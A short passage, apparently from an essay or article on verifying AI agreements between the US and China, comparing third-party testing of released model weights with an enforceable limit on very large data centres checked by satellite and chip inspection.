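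Some checks need less trust. When a Chinese lab publishes a model's weights, American testers can run the model and measure what it can do, as CAISI already does. But they learn whether the lab crossed a limit only after it has happened, and they learn nothing about models the lab doesn't release. A rule on very large data centres would be easier to enforce, because satellites can find the buildings and inspectors could count the chips. It would slow the biggest projects in both countries but would not affect the smaller training runs that produced most of this year's Claude models.
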